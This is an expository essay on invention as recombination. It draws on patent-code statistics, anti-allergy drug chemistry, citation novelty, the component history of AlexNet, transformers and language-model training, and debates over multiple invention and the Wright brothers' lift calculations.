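*Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, by Hyejin Youn and colleagues, covers American patents granted between 1790 and 2010. The researchers treat the patent office's technology codes as the parts that inventions combine. Each code identifies a broad class and a subclass within it. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. The system had 474 classes and about 161,000 codes at the time.

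An examiner gives every patent at least one code and may add any number of others. The codes describe only what is new about the invention, so a patent on a better turbine blade would not need codes for the rest of the engine.

Youn and colleagues explain their counting method with five imaginary patents.

| Year | Patent | Codes | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | yes |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | yes |
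| 2 | 3 | A, B | no |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | yes |
| 2 | 5 | E | yes |

These patents use five codes in four different combinations. Patent 3 doesn't add a combination because patent 2 already joined A and B. Patent 5 adds one, even though its only code also appears in patent 4, because a "combination" here is any set of codes, including a set of one.

Seventy-seven percent of patents have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12 percent of recent ones. About 60 percent of patents have a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share has stayed steady for two centuries. The other 40 percent reuse an existing set, which would almost never happen if inventors picked codes at random.

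The number of codes in use grew as fast as the number of patents until about 1870. Its growth then slowed sharply, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing together. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now depend almost entirely on combining technologies they already have.

Many of these combinations join closely related technologies. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew all of them from one class. The share fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War, then climbed back to about half.

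### How far to trust the codes

When the patent office creates a code, it also applies the code to older patents that fit. This lets researchers compare patents across two centuries, but it can make a category look older than it is. For example, the office created its nanotechnology class in 2004, but the earliest patent now in it dates from 1975.

Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, used the patent office's old records to count the main classes that existed at each date. The number grew at a roughly constant rate of about two and a half classes a year. When they repeated the count using today's classes, most seemed to appear in the nineteenth century, with fewer and fewer afterward. The sharp slowdown in codes after 1870 could therefore be partly due to applying a modern classification to the past. Lafond and Kim did not test this directly,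 because they counted main classes and not the much more detailed codes.

Their own count still supports a milder version of the slowdown. The number of classes grew roughly as the number of patents raised to the power 0.378, so ten times as many patents came with only about 2.4 times as many classes. New patents became less likely to need a new class, even though classes were added at a steady rate each year.

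Classes also reflect the needs of the people who use them. In 1868 the patent office gave sewing machines and paper their own classes, partly to divide the work fairly among its examiners. Nineteenth-century classes mostly followed industries, so a device for cooling beer and one for cooling milk belonged to different classes. The office later reorganized the classes around what inventions do, and classified both devices as heat exchangers. A cooler that worked for both drinks could have looked like a combination of two fields under the old system, but not under the new one. Such changes are common, and 40 percent of the patents granted in 1976 are now in a different main class.

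The steady 60 percent also depends on treating each patent's whole set of codes as one combination. A patent with codes A, B and C counts as a new combination even if earlier patents had joined A with B, B with C, and A with C. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that American patents had made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. Both results can be true if patents increasingly have long lists of codes that earlier patents had already paired.

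More fundamentally, a list of codes does not show how an invention came about. An examiner may give a compound discovered by accident one code for its structure and another for its use. A machine assembled from dozens of old parts may get a single code, because everything new about it falls into one category. The 77 percent is therefore not the share of inventions that people made by recombination, which by Arthur's definition would be close to 100 percent. Patents also leave out inventions that companies keep secret and most failed combinations.

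### Anti-allergy drugs as sets of chemical groups

In chemistry, the list of parts depends less on anyone's judgment. A functional group is a small cluster of atoms that largely determines how a molecule behaves, and software can identify the groups in a drug from its structure. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, used this method on 13,786 anti-allergy drugs that companies patented between 1990 and 2010. Most were never approved. The drugs contained 1,044 different groups, and a typical drug had about five.

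Teng calls a drug novel if it has a chemical group that no earlier anti-allergy drug had. A recombination has only known groups, but in a set the company had not used before. A refinement reuses the set from one of the company's earlier drugs, perhaps on a different carbon backbone. One drug from 1986, for example, has two groups found in the active ingredient of Benadryl and one found in that of Allegra.

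| Type of drug | 1990 | 2010 | 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Recombination | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Refinement | 12% | 10% | 8% |

Some of the 79 percent comes from judging newness company by company. If a set has to be new to the whole market, the share of recombinations falls to 65 percent. A high share is also likely because 1,044 groups can form about 10 trillion sets of five, so a chemist who gave no thought to combining anything would still often end up with a new set. But the measure does resemble how medicinal chemists work, since they commonly keep the core of a molecule and swap the groups attached to it.

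The decline in novel drugs is harder to interpret. Teng's database has few drugs from before 1985, so some groups that seemed new in 1990 may have appeared in older drugs missing from it. This would exaggerate novelty in the early years and therefore the decline. A group also counts as new the first time it appears in an allergy drug, even if chemists had long used it in other medicines.

Teng estimated the drugs' value from the stock market's response to their patents. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, patents on novel drugs were worth 183 percent more than patents on refinements. The premium over refinements was 95 percent for recombinations that borrowed a group from other companies' drugs and 73 percent for those that used only the company's own groups. These estimates are imprecise, and the evidence that all three types were worth more than refinements is stronger than the evidence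 that novel drugs were worth more than recombinations. Among drugs that never reached trials, no type was clearly worth more than another.

A new group thus seems to be worth more when it succeeds, but whether a company should look for one also depends on how often the search fails and how much the failures cost. The database may undercount these failures by missing candidates that failed early screening.

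### Taking recombination out of the model

Teng's estimates of how much recombination contributes to growth come from a model that he fitted to the drug data. In the model, a company can recombine groups it already knows or search for one that is new to it. A group that is new to the company may turn out to be one that a competitor already uses. If I stands for the stock of groups known to anyone, the chance that a find is new to the whole market is

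(1 + I)^(−θ).

I is an index rather than a count. With Teng's values, I starts at 0.23 and θ is 6, so about 29 percent of finds are new to the market at first. When I reaches 1, fewer than 2 percent are.

Teng then makes recombination impossible. Growth, which he measures by how quickly new products displace old ones, falls by about 80 percent in the short run and to zero in the long run.

The 80 percent figure largely reflects the model's inputs, because recombinations make up roughly 80 percent of new products at the start. The fall to zero follows from the formula, which makes discoveries that are new to the market ever rarer as the stock grows. If chemists could keep discovering new groups at a steady rate, growth without recombination would slow but need not stop.

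Teng also assumes that companies can keep making new products from known groups indefinitely, so growth in his full model continues even after new groups have almost stopped appearing. In Jones's model, growth would end if no new ingredients arrived. The drug data cover only 21 years, during which new groups were still arriving, so they cannot show which assumption is better.

### Unfamiliar combinations vary more

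*Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) uses patent citations to study how the familiarity of components affects an invention's success. Fleming concluded that trying new components and new combinations leads to less useful inventions on average, but also to more variable results, with more breakthroughs as well as more failures.

A company might accept a lower average profit for a better chance of a very large one. In a made-up example, familiar projects earn $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million, and unfamiliar ones earn $8 million, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If profits follow a bell curve, the chance of earning more than $25 million is about 1 in 740 for a familiar project and 1 in 22 for an unfamiliar one. A company that can afford only one project would probably choose the familiar kind, but one that can start many and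 drop the bad ones early might do better with the unfamiliar kind, for the same reason that variation makes a module more valuable in Clark and Baldwin's theory.

Beyond a certain point, more reuse of components went with more variation in results, although Fleming had expected reuse to make results more predictable. One possible explanation is that inventors who have exhausted a component's obvious uses turn to stranger ones.

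His data probably understate how badly unfamiliar combinations do on average. People seldom patent inventions that do not work, so if unfamiliar combinations fail more often, more of their failures will be missing from the patent records.

### Mostly familiar, with something unusual

Scientific papers show a related pattern. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers by looking at which journals appeared together in their reference lists. For every pair of journals, they compared the actual number of joint appearances with the numbers they got after shuffling the citations at random:

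z = (actual number − average after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling.

A pair with a positive z is conventional, and one with a negative z is unusual. In 1980, for example, the journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi et al. called a paper highly conventional if its median z was in the top half of all papers. They said it had an unusual element if its 10th-percentile z was below zero, meaning that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A hit was a paper in the most-cited 5 percent over the eight years after publication. The table shows the number of hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000.

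| | With an unusual element | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were very conventional overall but included some unusual pairs. "Less conventional" is a relative term here. Fewer than 4 percent of papers had a median pair that was rarer than expected by chance, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that is unusual throughout. It also doesn't contradict Fleming's finding of a lower average for new combinations, because a hit rate measures only the chance of a big success.

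*Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (2015) applies a similar method to pairs of patent codes. It finds that patents get more citations when they add something novel to conventional pairs. It also finds that patents have become more conventional over time, with occasional combinations across fields, which agrees with Clancy.

Reference lists have the same weakness as patent codes, because they show how authors presented an idea rather than how they reached it. Uzzi and his co-authors mention that Newton explained gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in working it out. A study of his sources could easily miss the newest part of his method. Conventional papers may also attract citations because they belong to busy areas of research with many potential readers. The pattern held when the researchers examined 243 fields separately,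 but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because some topics within a field are busier than others.

Unusual pairs appeared in almost 50 percent of papers by three or more authors, compared with about 36 percent of papers by one author, and the teams' papers were just as conventional overall. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) reports a similar pattern in American industry, where research labs produced a disproportionate share of the inventions that relied on radically new combinations, especially when teams filed the patents. This fits Benjamin Jones's argument that specialists increasingly need one another's knowledge, though ambitious projects may also attract larger teams.

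Which kind of combination is best may also depend on how success is defined. *The double-edged sword of recombination* found that economically valuable patents tended to combine a broader range of knowledge, while patents that introduced new topics came more often from searching within a narrow field. Inventors may need to know a field in depth to notice where something new is possible. For example, the breakthrough patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, looks narrow in the records because 20 of its 24 technology codes belong to the same class.

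## Deep learning as an assembly of older parts

Patent codes and reference lists show only roughly what went into an invention. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has left a better record. Researchers usually publish their designs and cite the work they borrowed from, and they often report what happens when they remove a part.

### What went into AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and in 2012 it won the annual ImageNet contest. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

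AlexNet's convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, so the same few weights can detect an edge or a patch of fur anywhere. A filter in the first layer has 363 weights, whereas a unit connected to every color value in the image would need about 150,000. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the design to the neocognitron, a network Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. He took inspiration from the visual cortex of cats.

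Backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time using the chain rule of calculus. This takes only a few times as much work as running the network once, whereas testing a small change to each of AlexNet's 60 million weights would take 60 million runs. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) credits Paul Werbos with the method in 1974, while *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, traces its development from 1960 to 1981. The survey dates the use of backpropagation in convolutional networks to 1989.

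Rectified units replace negative values with zero. Many earlier networks used smooth functions that flatten at both ends, where the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Fukushima used rectified units in 1969.

Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. This makes it harder for the network to overfit, or memorize its training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Hinton's group had described dropout only a few months before the contest, but *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists a forerunner for dropout, as well as for rectified units and backpropagation.

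The training images came from ImageNet, a dataset published in 2009 that was itself a combination of existing parts. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet's makers used crowdsourcing to label over 14 million images with categories from WordNet, an existing database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The contest used about 1.2 million of the images. Training AlexNet on them took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. The network was split between the cards because it did not fit in the memory of one.

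The table shows what AlexNet's makers reported about each part. Error is the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| Part | Date | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 1980 | removing any middle layer added about 2 points to the error |
| Backpropagation | 1960–1981 | no separate test |
| Rectified units | 1969 | a smaller test network learned six times as fast |
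| Dropout | 2012 | prevented substantial overfitting, but about doubled the training steps |
| ImageNet | 2009 | no separate test |
| A second GPU | 2010 | allowed twice as many filters and cut the error by 1.7 points |

These effects can't be added together to get a total, because most of the tests changed one thing in an otherwise finished network. The makers also attributed a 1.4-point improvement to normalizing neighboring outputs, but later designers found this step unnecessary.

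### Whether a combination was what was missing

Researchers combined the oldest parts, convolution and backpropagation, in 1989, and banks used the resulting networks to read checks in the 1990s. AlexNet was a much larger version of these networks, which already worked on small images.

Dan Cireşan and colleagues tested whether more computing power alone could make an old method competitive. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained plain networks, without convolution, by ordinary backpropagation on graphics cards. The plain method misread 35 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test (0.35 percent), compared with 40 for a convolutional network from 2003. The difference is small, so the plain method had caught up but was not clearly better. The researchers also distorted the training digits to get more variety, so they added data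 as well as computing power.

A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported that the cards were more than 50 times as fast as ordinary processors. At that ratio, AlexNet would have taken about nine months to train on two ordinary processors, but at the ratio of 2.5 that Intel's researchers found for well-tuned programs, it would have taken two weeks. A determined laboratory might therefore have trained it without GPUs in 2012. But computers in 1989 were more than a thousand times slower, so even at the lower ratio the same training would have taken decades.

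The amount of data mattered too. AlexNet overfitted badly without dropout even with 1.2 million images, and most earlier collections of labeled photographs had only tens of thousands. Nobody ran the full set of comparisons, removing each ingredient in turn, but the dates suggest that data and computing power were the main things missing before about 2010. After that, researchers only had to put the parts together and make them work, which took about two years.

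The contest's later results separate the ingredients a little better.

| Year | Winner | Error (five guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained human gets about 5 percent of the images wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) notes that the dataset stayed the same from 2012, so the fall in the error rate from 16.4 to 6.7 percent did not come from new contest images. Better designs and more computing can explain it, but the error rates alone do not show how much each contributed.

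### The transformer

Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for translation. Its central part is attention, a way for the network to decide which other words matter for interpreting a given word. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, a query, a key and a value. It scores the word's query against every key, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the lists stacked into tables Q, K and V, this is

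Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights and d is the length of a key. The square root keeps long keys from producing extreme scores. In the transformer d is 64, so the network divides by 8. Without the division, a word that scored 8 against another's 0 would get 99.97 percent of the weight. With it, the word gets 73 percent.

Attention dates from 2014, when researchers added it to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and removed the recurrence, much as Whittle had removed the piston engine from the jet. A recurrent network needs 50 successive steps for a 50-word sentence, while attention can compare all 2,500 pairs of words at once, which suits a GPU. A few earlier systems had used attention without recurrence, but for simpler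 tasks than translation.

Most of the other parts were only a few years old.

| Part | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | add a layer's input to its output, so signals survive many layers | 2015 |
| Layer normalization | keeps the numbers in a layer within a steady range | 2016 |
| Adam | chooses the size of each weight's adjustments during training | 2014 |
| Byte-pair encoding | splits rare words into common pieces | 1994, for compressing data |

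The Transformer, introduced for translation in 2017, took its residual connections from ResNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in 2015. The base Transformer outperformed the best earlier English-to-German system with about 1/23 of the training computation.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested variations of the design using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The base model scored 25.8. The score fell by 0.9 points with one set of attention weights per layer instead of eight, by 1.2 without dropout, and by 2.1 with two layers instead of six. Replacing their formula for marking word order with learned values made almost no difference. They published no test without residual connections, layer normalization or Adam, so the paper shows that the combination works but not that every part is necessary.

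The transformer appeared about a year after the newest part in the table. Researchers combined the parts almost as soon as they were all available, so there was no long wait for hardware or data to explain.

### From the transformer to models that reason and use tools

In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model combined the transformer with pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. Google researchers had already pretrained recurrent networks in 2015. By 2020, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

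Learning from human feedback came from a different line of work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. For language models, people compare two answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

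A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

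Also in 2022, Google researchers found that large models solved more math problems when the prompt showed worked steps. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 combined such steps with reinforcement learning. In the basic version, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Tool use required even less new technology, because search engines, calculators and programming languages already existed. Developers had to train the model to write requests that other software could carry out.

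Some of these combinations would have failed a few years earlier. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 20 tries, 64 attempts will include a success 96 percent of the time, but if it solves the problem once in a million tries, 64 attempts will almost never include one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that both human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also considers it likely that reasoning training works better at larger scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. A capable pretrained model therefore probably had to come first, and making one took a great deal of computing power.

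### Dividing the credit between algorithms, data and scale

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that multiplies it by more than 15,000 in six years. Researchers also measure better methods by how much computing they save. If a new method matches the old performance with a third of the computing, its efficiency gain is 3.

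In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of that gain. They swapped individual parts of a small transformer for older ones and found that most of the newer parts less than doubled its efficiency. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM (a recurrent network of the 1990s) to the transformer, made models 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale.

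Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of it was designed for a different engine, which would lead one to overestimate how much the modern engine had contributed. Because of this dependence between parts, which McNerney and his co-authors modeled, one-at-a-time tests like AlexNet's can exaggerate what each part adds.

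The gain from the transformer, however, grew with the amount of computing. For both kinds of network, the avoidable part of the prediction error followed the rule

error = A · C^(−α),

where C is the computing used in training. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To match an LSTM trained with C, a transformer therefore needs computing proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72, and its advantage grows as C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget nearly doubles the advantage. Within the experiments it rose from 7.9 to 29.

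Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total. The transformer was a single combination made in 2017, but its gains grew as companies spent more, which looks like a steady stream of inventions in the statistics.

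The total is much less certain than the pattern. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 100,000 times as much computing. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers gets about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

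Those experiments left out improvements in training data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested them in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training models with every combination of seven public model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text alone made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they improved efficiency 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, so here too, testing improvements separately exaggerates their combined effect.

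Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little, because much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. Careful filtering of training text, by contrast, may help small models most. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough computing power, not filtering at all works best.

The performance of the best models seems to come mostly from scale. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier models' performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold for those models, while methods shared across the industry gave a 7.5-fold gain. Smaller models depended more on better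 methods, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

These percentages count anything that works only at scale as a contribution of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to describe the difficulty. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the training compute, so a better algorithm always helps. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If the truth is near the second, there is no general answer to which input deserves the credit, because the scarcer one limits what the other can contribute.

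The data in the comparison of 809 models also end just as reasoning training was spreading. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this training improved the first reasoning models as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have, though they cost more to run. It also notes that models improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and thinks this was probably due to better data.

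### Which steps added new parts

Several steps in this history look more like new components than new combinations. Attention, residual connections and dropout are operations that designers could use in many kinds of network, and ImageNet was a new dataset. AlexNet, the first GPT and tool-using models are much better examples of recombination. The transformer is a mixed case, because most of its parts already existed but much of its speed came from removing recurrence.

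Computing power is an input that people can buy more of, but it also changes which combinations are worth making, so it does not fit neatly under either heading. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, somebody would have by now, because with today's computing budgets even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. On a small machine in 2012, the advantage might have been too slight to notice.

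Researchers also found that scaling up networks trained to predict text enabled them to translate, do arithmetic and follow examples in a prompt. This resembles a new phenomenon in Arthur's sense. As with Röntgen's X-rays, nobody could have deduced these abilities from the equipment alone.

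## Whether the account explains invention or only redescribes it

Critics suspect that the combinatorial account fits finished inventions so well because it would fit any invention. Anyone can list the parts of AlexNet, the jet engine or the laser printer now that they exist, but every manufactured thing has parts. If an invention had come a century earlier, or if people had invented something quite different, the result would still have had parts that already existed. And if one part has no obvious ancestor, a defender of the account can credit it to a newly captured phenomenon.

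The reviewer of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology asks whether anyone before Arthur seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies and from natural phenomena. The reviewer argues that a theory should make predictions and refute its rivals, and that Arthur's does little of either. The circuit simulation did not change the reviewer's mind, who compares it to a program by Doug Lenat that rediscovered prime numbers from a few general rules but never got much further. The reviewer guesses that the circuits would not have either.

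People also tend to identify an invention's parts only after it has been made. In *Technology*, a paper that extends the combinatorial view, Felin and Singell point out that inventors have no fixed set of components. For example, the ground was something to walk on until hunters dug pits in it to trap large animals. Even supporters of the theory accept a version of this. In *Creative evolution in economics*, Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023) define a person's adjacent possible as what that person comes to know between one moment and the next, and call it "a retrospective description".

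The objection is slightly overstated, because some people held other views. Ogburn and his contemporaries were arguing against a widespread belief in genius, and Basalla thinks that technology changes gradually. Arthur also set himself a modest task in 2007, using "theory" in the dictionary sense of a systematic statement of the principles involved. Such a statement can be useful without predicting anything, as an anatomy textbook is. But anatomy does not explain why a species appeared when it did, so claims about the timing of inventions need separate evidence.

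### What would count against the account

The table sorts the main claims that Arthur and others have made about combination.

| Claim | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies consist of technologies and use phenomena | true by definition | nothing |
| Small modifications do not add up to a radically new technology | testable, if "radically new" has a fixed meaning | a series of small changes that led to a new principle |
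| Some inventions have to wait for others | testable | a practical version without the supposed prerequisite |
| Inventions cluster after a key component appears | testable | no increase after components chosen in advance |
| Several people make the same invention once the parts are ready | testable | mostly lone inventors, or long delays |
| The same technologies would appear if history ran again | not directly testable | a second run of history |
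| The adjacent possible has a definite size | untestable without an agreed definition of a step | nothing |

Kevin Kelly points out in *Progression of the Inevitable* that to prove an invention was inevitable, one would have to run history more than once and get the same result each time. Arthur and Polak could repeat the process with circuits, and the order of invention varied between runs.

### Whether prerequisites fix the order

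The claim that no invention appears before its parts is trivially true. It becomes testable if it adds that no other parts would have worked. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, suggests that good evidence would show that people badly wanted the invention, that several had seriously tried to make it, that their versions fell measurably short, and that a new component made up the difference.

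The electronic computer meets this standard. The Harvard Mark I was a working, well-publicized machine that used relays. ENIAC, completed in 1945 with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, was about 600 times as fast at division and over 2,000 times as fast at multiplication. The Roots of Progress concludes that nobody could have built a computer before the triode, which it dates to 1907. That conclusion depends on counting only practical machines as computers, since the relay machines did compute. The rule is sensible, but a historian who chose the threshold for practicality after looking at the dates could make almost any component look essential.

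It is harder to show that an invention could have come earlier. The first forerunner of the bicycle reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer than the wood and iron it otherwise seems to need. The cotton gin and the flying shuttle are better examples of inventions that may have come late, because they solved obvious problems in a major industry.

Prerequisites limit how early an invention can come, but they do not determine when it will. Almost four decades passed between the triode and ENIAC, perhaps because early tubes were unreliable or because nobody had the right idea. In an excerpt on (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who says that everything needed for the maser, the laser's predecessor, existed for decades before Charles Townes put it together. AlexNet, by contrast, appeared within about two years of the necessary data and computing power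 becoming available.

The evidence for clusters is less firm. Many inventions followed steam power, but that is also why historians call steam a key invention. A fair test would choose the components first and then count the inventions that followed. Ogburn expected a quiet period after each burst and admitted that none had followed steam. He suggested that too little time had passed, or that another major invention might arrive before the pace slowed. Since either explanation could account for a missing quiet period, it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

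### How often people invent the same thing independently

In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, oxygen, photography and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers within hours of each other. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases. He remarked that people had been noticing this pattern independently of one another since at least the early nineteenth century.

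Most of the entries in the 1922 list are scientific or mathematical discoveries rather than devices, and some are only loosely simultaneous. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, but the three botanists listed with him did not publish theirs until 1900. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's.

A more basic problem is that the list has no denominator. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, because they weren't drawn from a complete set of ideas. Ogburn did not think a list of inventions made only once would count against him, since nobody has a reason to reinvent something already widely known. He was right, but that also means we can't assume every invention made only once would otherwise have been made again.

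To estimate how often multiple invention occurs, Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* uses a Wikipedia timeline to select about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, then looks for other people who had worked on each. The table compares his results with rates that Clancy collected or estimated.

| Sample | Share with more than one inventor or discoverer |
|---|---|
| Major inventions, counting plausible descriptions and serious attempts | 55% |
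| Major inventions, counting only successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Scientists' research projects, from a 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| US patent applications, from priority disputes decided in 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. Potter's figures are high, but lower than that would suggest, and the larger one includes ideas that nobody could have built. For example, Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, when the available materials would almost certainly have prevented it from working. Potter also had to judge which efforts were independent, to avoid counting cases like vulcanized rubber, where Thomas Hancock began work on his process after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's product.

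Much of the gap between the rows is probably due to differences in importance. More research groups worked on proteins that looked likely to attract many citations, and the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. The patent figure is also low because it includes only formal disputes and leaves out people who dropped a project when they learned of a rival.

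These rates affect how much invention depends on any one person. Suppose an inventor gives up, and each year there is a 2 to 3 percent chance that somebody else will succeed. Clancy calculates that the chance of nobody succeeding within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, as it might be for an idea many people recognize as important, the figure falls to 12 percent. He concludes that the main lines of knowledge would probably have developed much as they did, but that the smaller ones could easily have developed differently.

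Wars can separate research communities, which provides a partial substitute for running history twice. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides lost most of their access to each other's journals. A study of their papers' titles found that the two sides' research became less similar every year until the war ended. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had hardly touched. After it ended, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The two sides had started from much the same knowledge, so that knowledge did not determine what they would do next. Engineers facing the same practical need might diverge less than these scientists and mathematicians did.

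Simultaneous invention also does not show that new components were responsible. Potter attributes it both to new knowledge, such as how electricity behaves, which leads many people to similar uses, and to important problems, which attract many people who draw on the same materials. For example, seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, and rust had long been a costly problem. Frequent duplication is good evidence against the idea that progress depends on a few geniuses, but it fits an account based on demand about as well as one based on combination.

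### Inventors with a theory of what could work

The combinatorial account does not explain how an inventor finds a good combination among so many useless ones. Koppl and his co-authors remark that the Wright brothers knew what to combine, so they did not try to build a flying machine from locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds. Felin and Singell ask how the brothers knew what to combine.

Felin and Singell answer that people start with a theory, meaning an idea of what causes what. A theory makes certain objects stand out as useful. If wind from an open window blows papers off a desk, a phone looks like a paperweight because its weight now matters. Felin and Singell call this salience. They contrast it with the view of Koppl and his co-authors that progress comes from "tinkering, not thinkering".

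Powered flight is their main test case. The Wrights began a systematic study in 1899, and by 1901 they had divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. Their gliders produced less lift than they expected from the tables of the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing surfaces. Felin and Singell say that Lilienthal's figures were wrong. The larger error was actually in a standard number that the Wrights used with them, called the Smeaton coefficient. The formula for lift was

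L = k · S · V² · C,

where S is the wing's area, V its speed through the air, and C a value from the tables for the wing's shape and angle. The usual value of k, the Smeaton coefficient, was 0.005 in the units of the time. The Wrights found that it should be about 0.0033, so the old value had made them expect roughly 50 percent too much lift.

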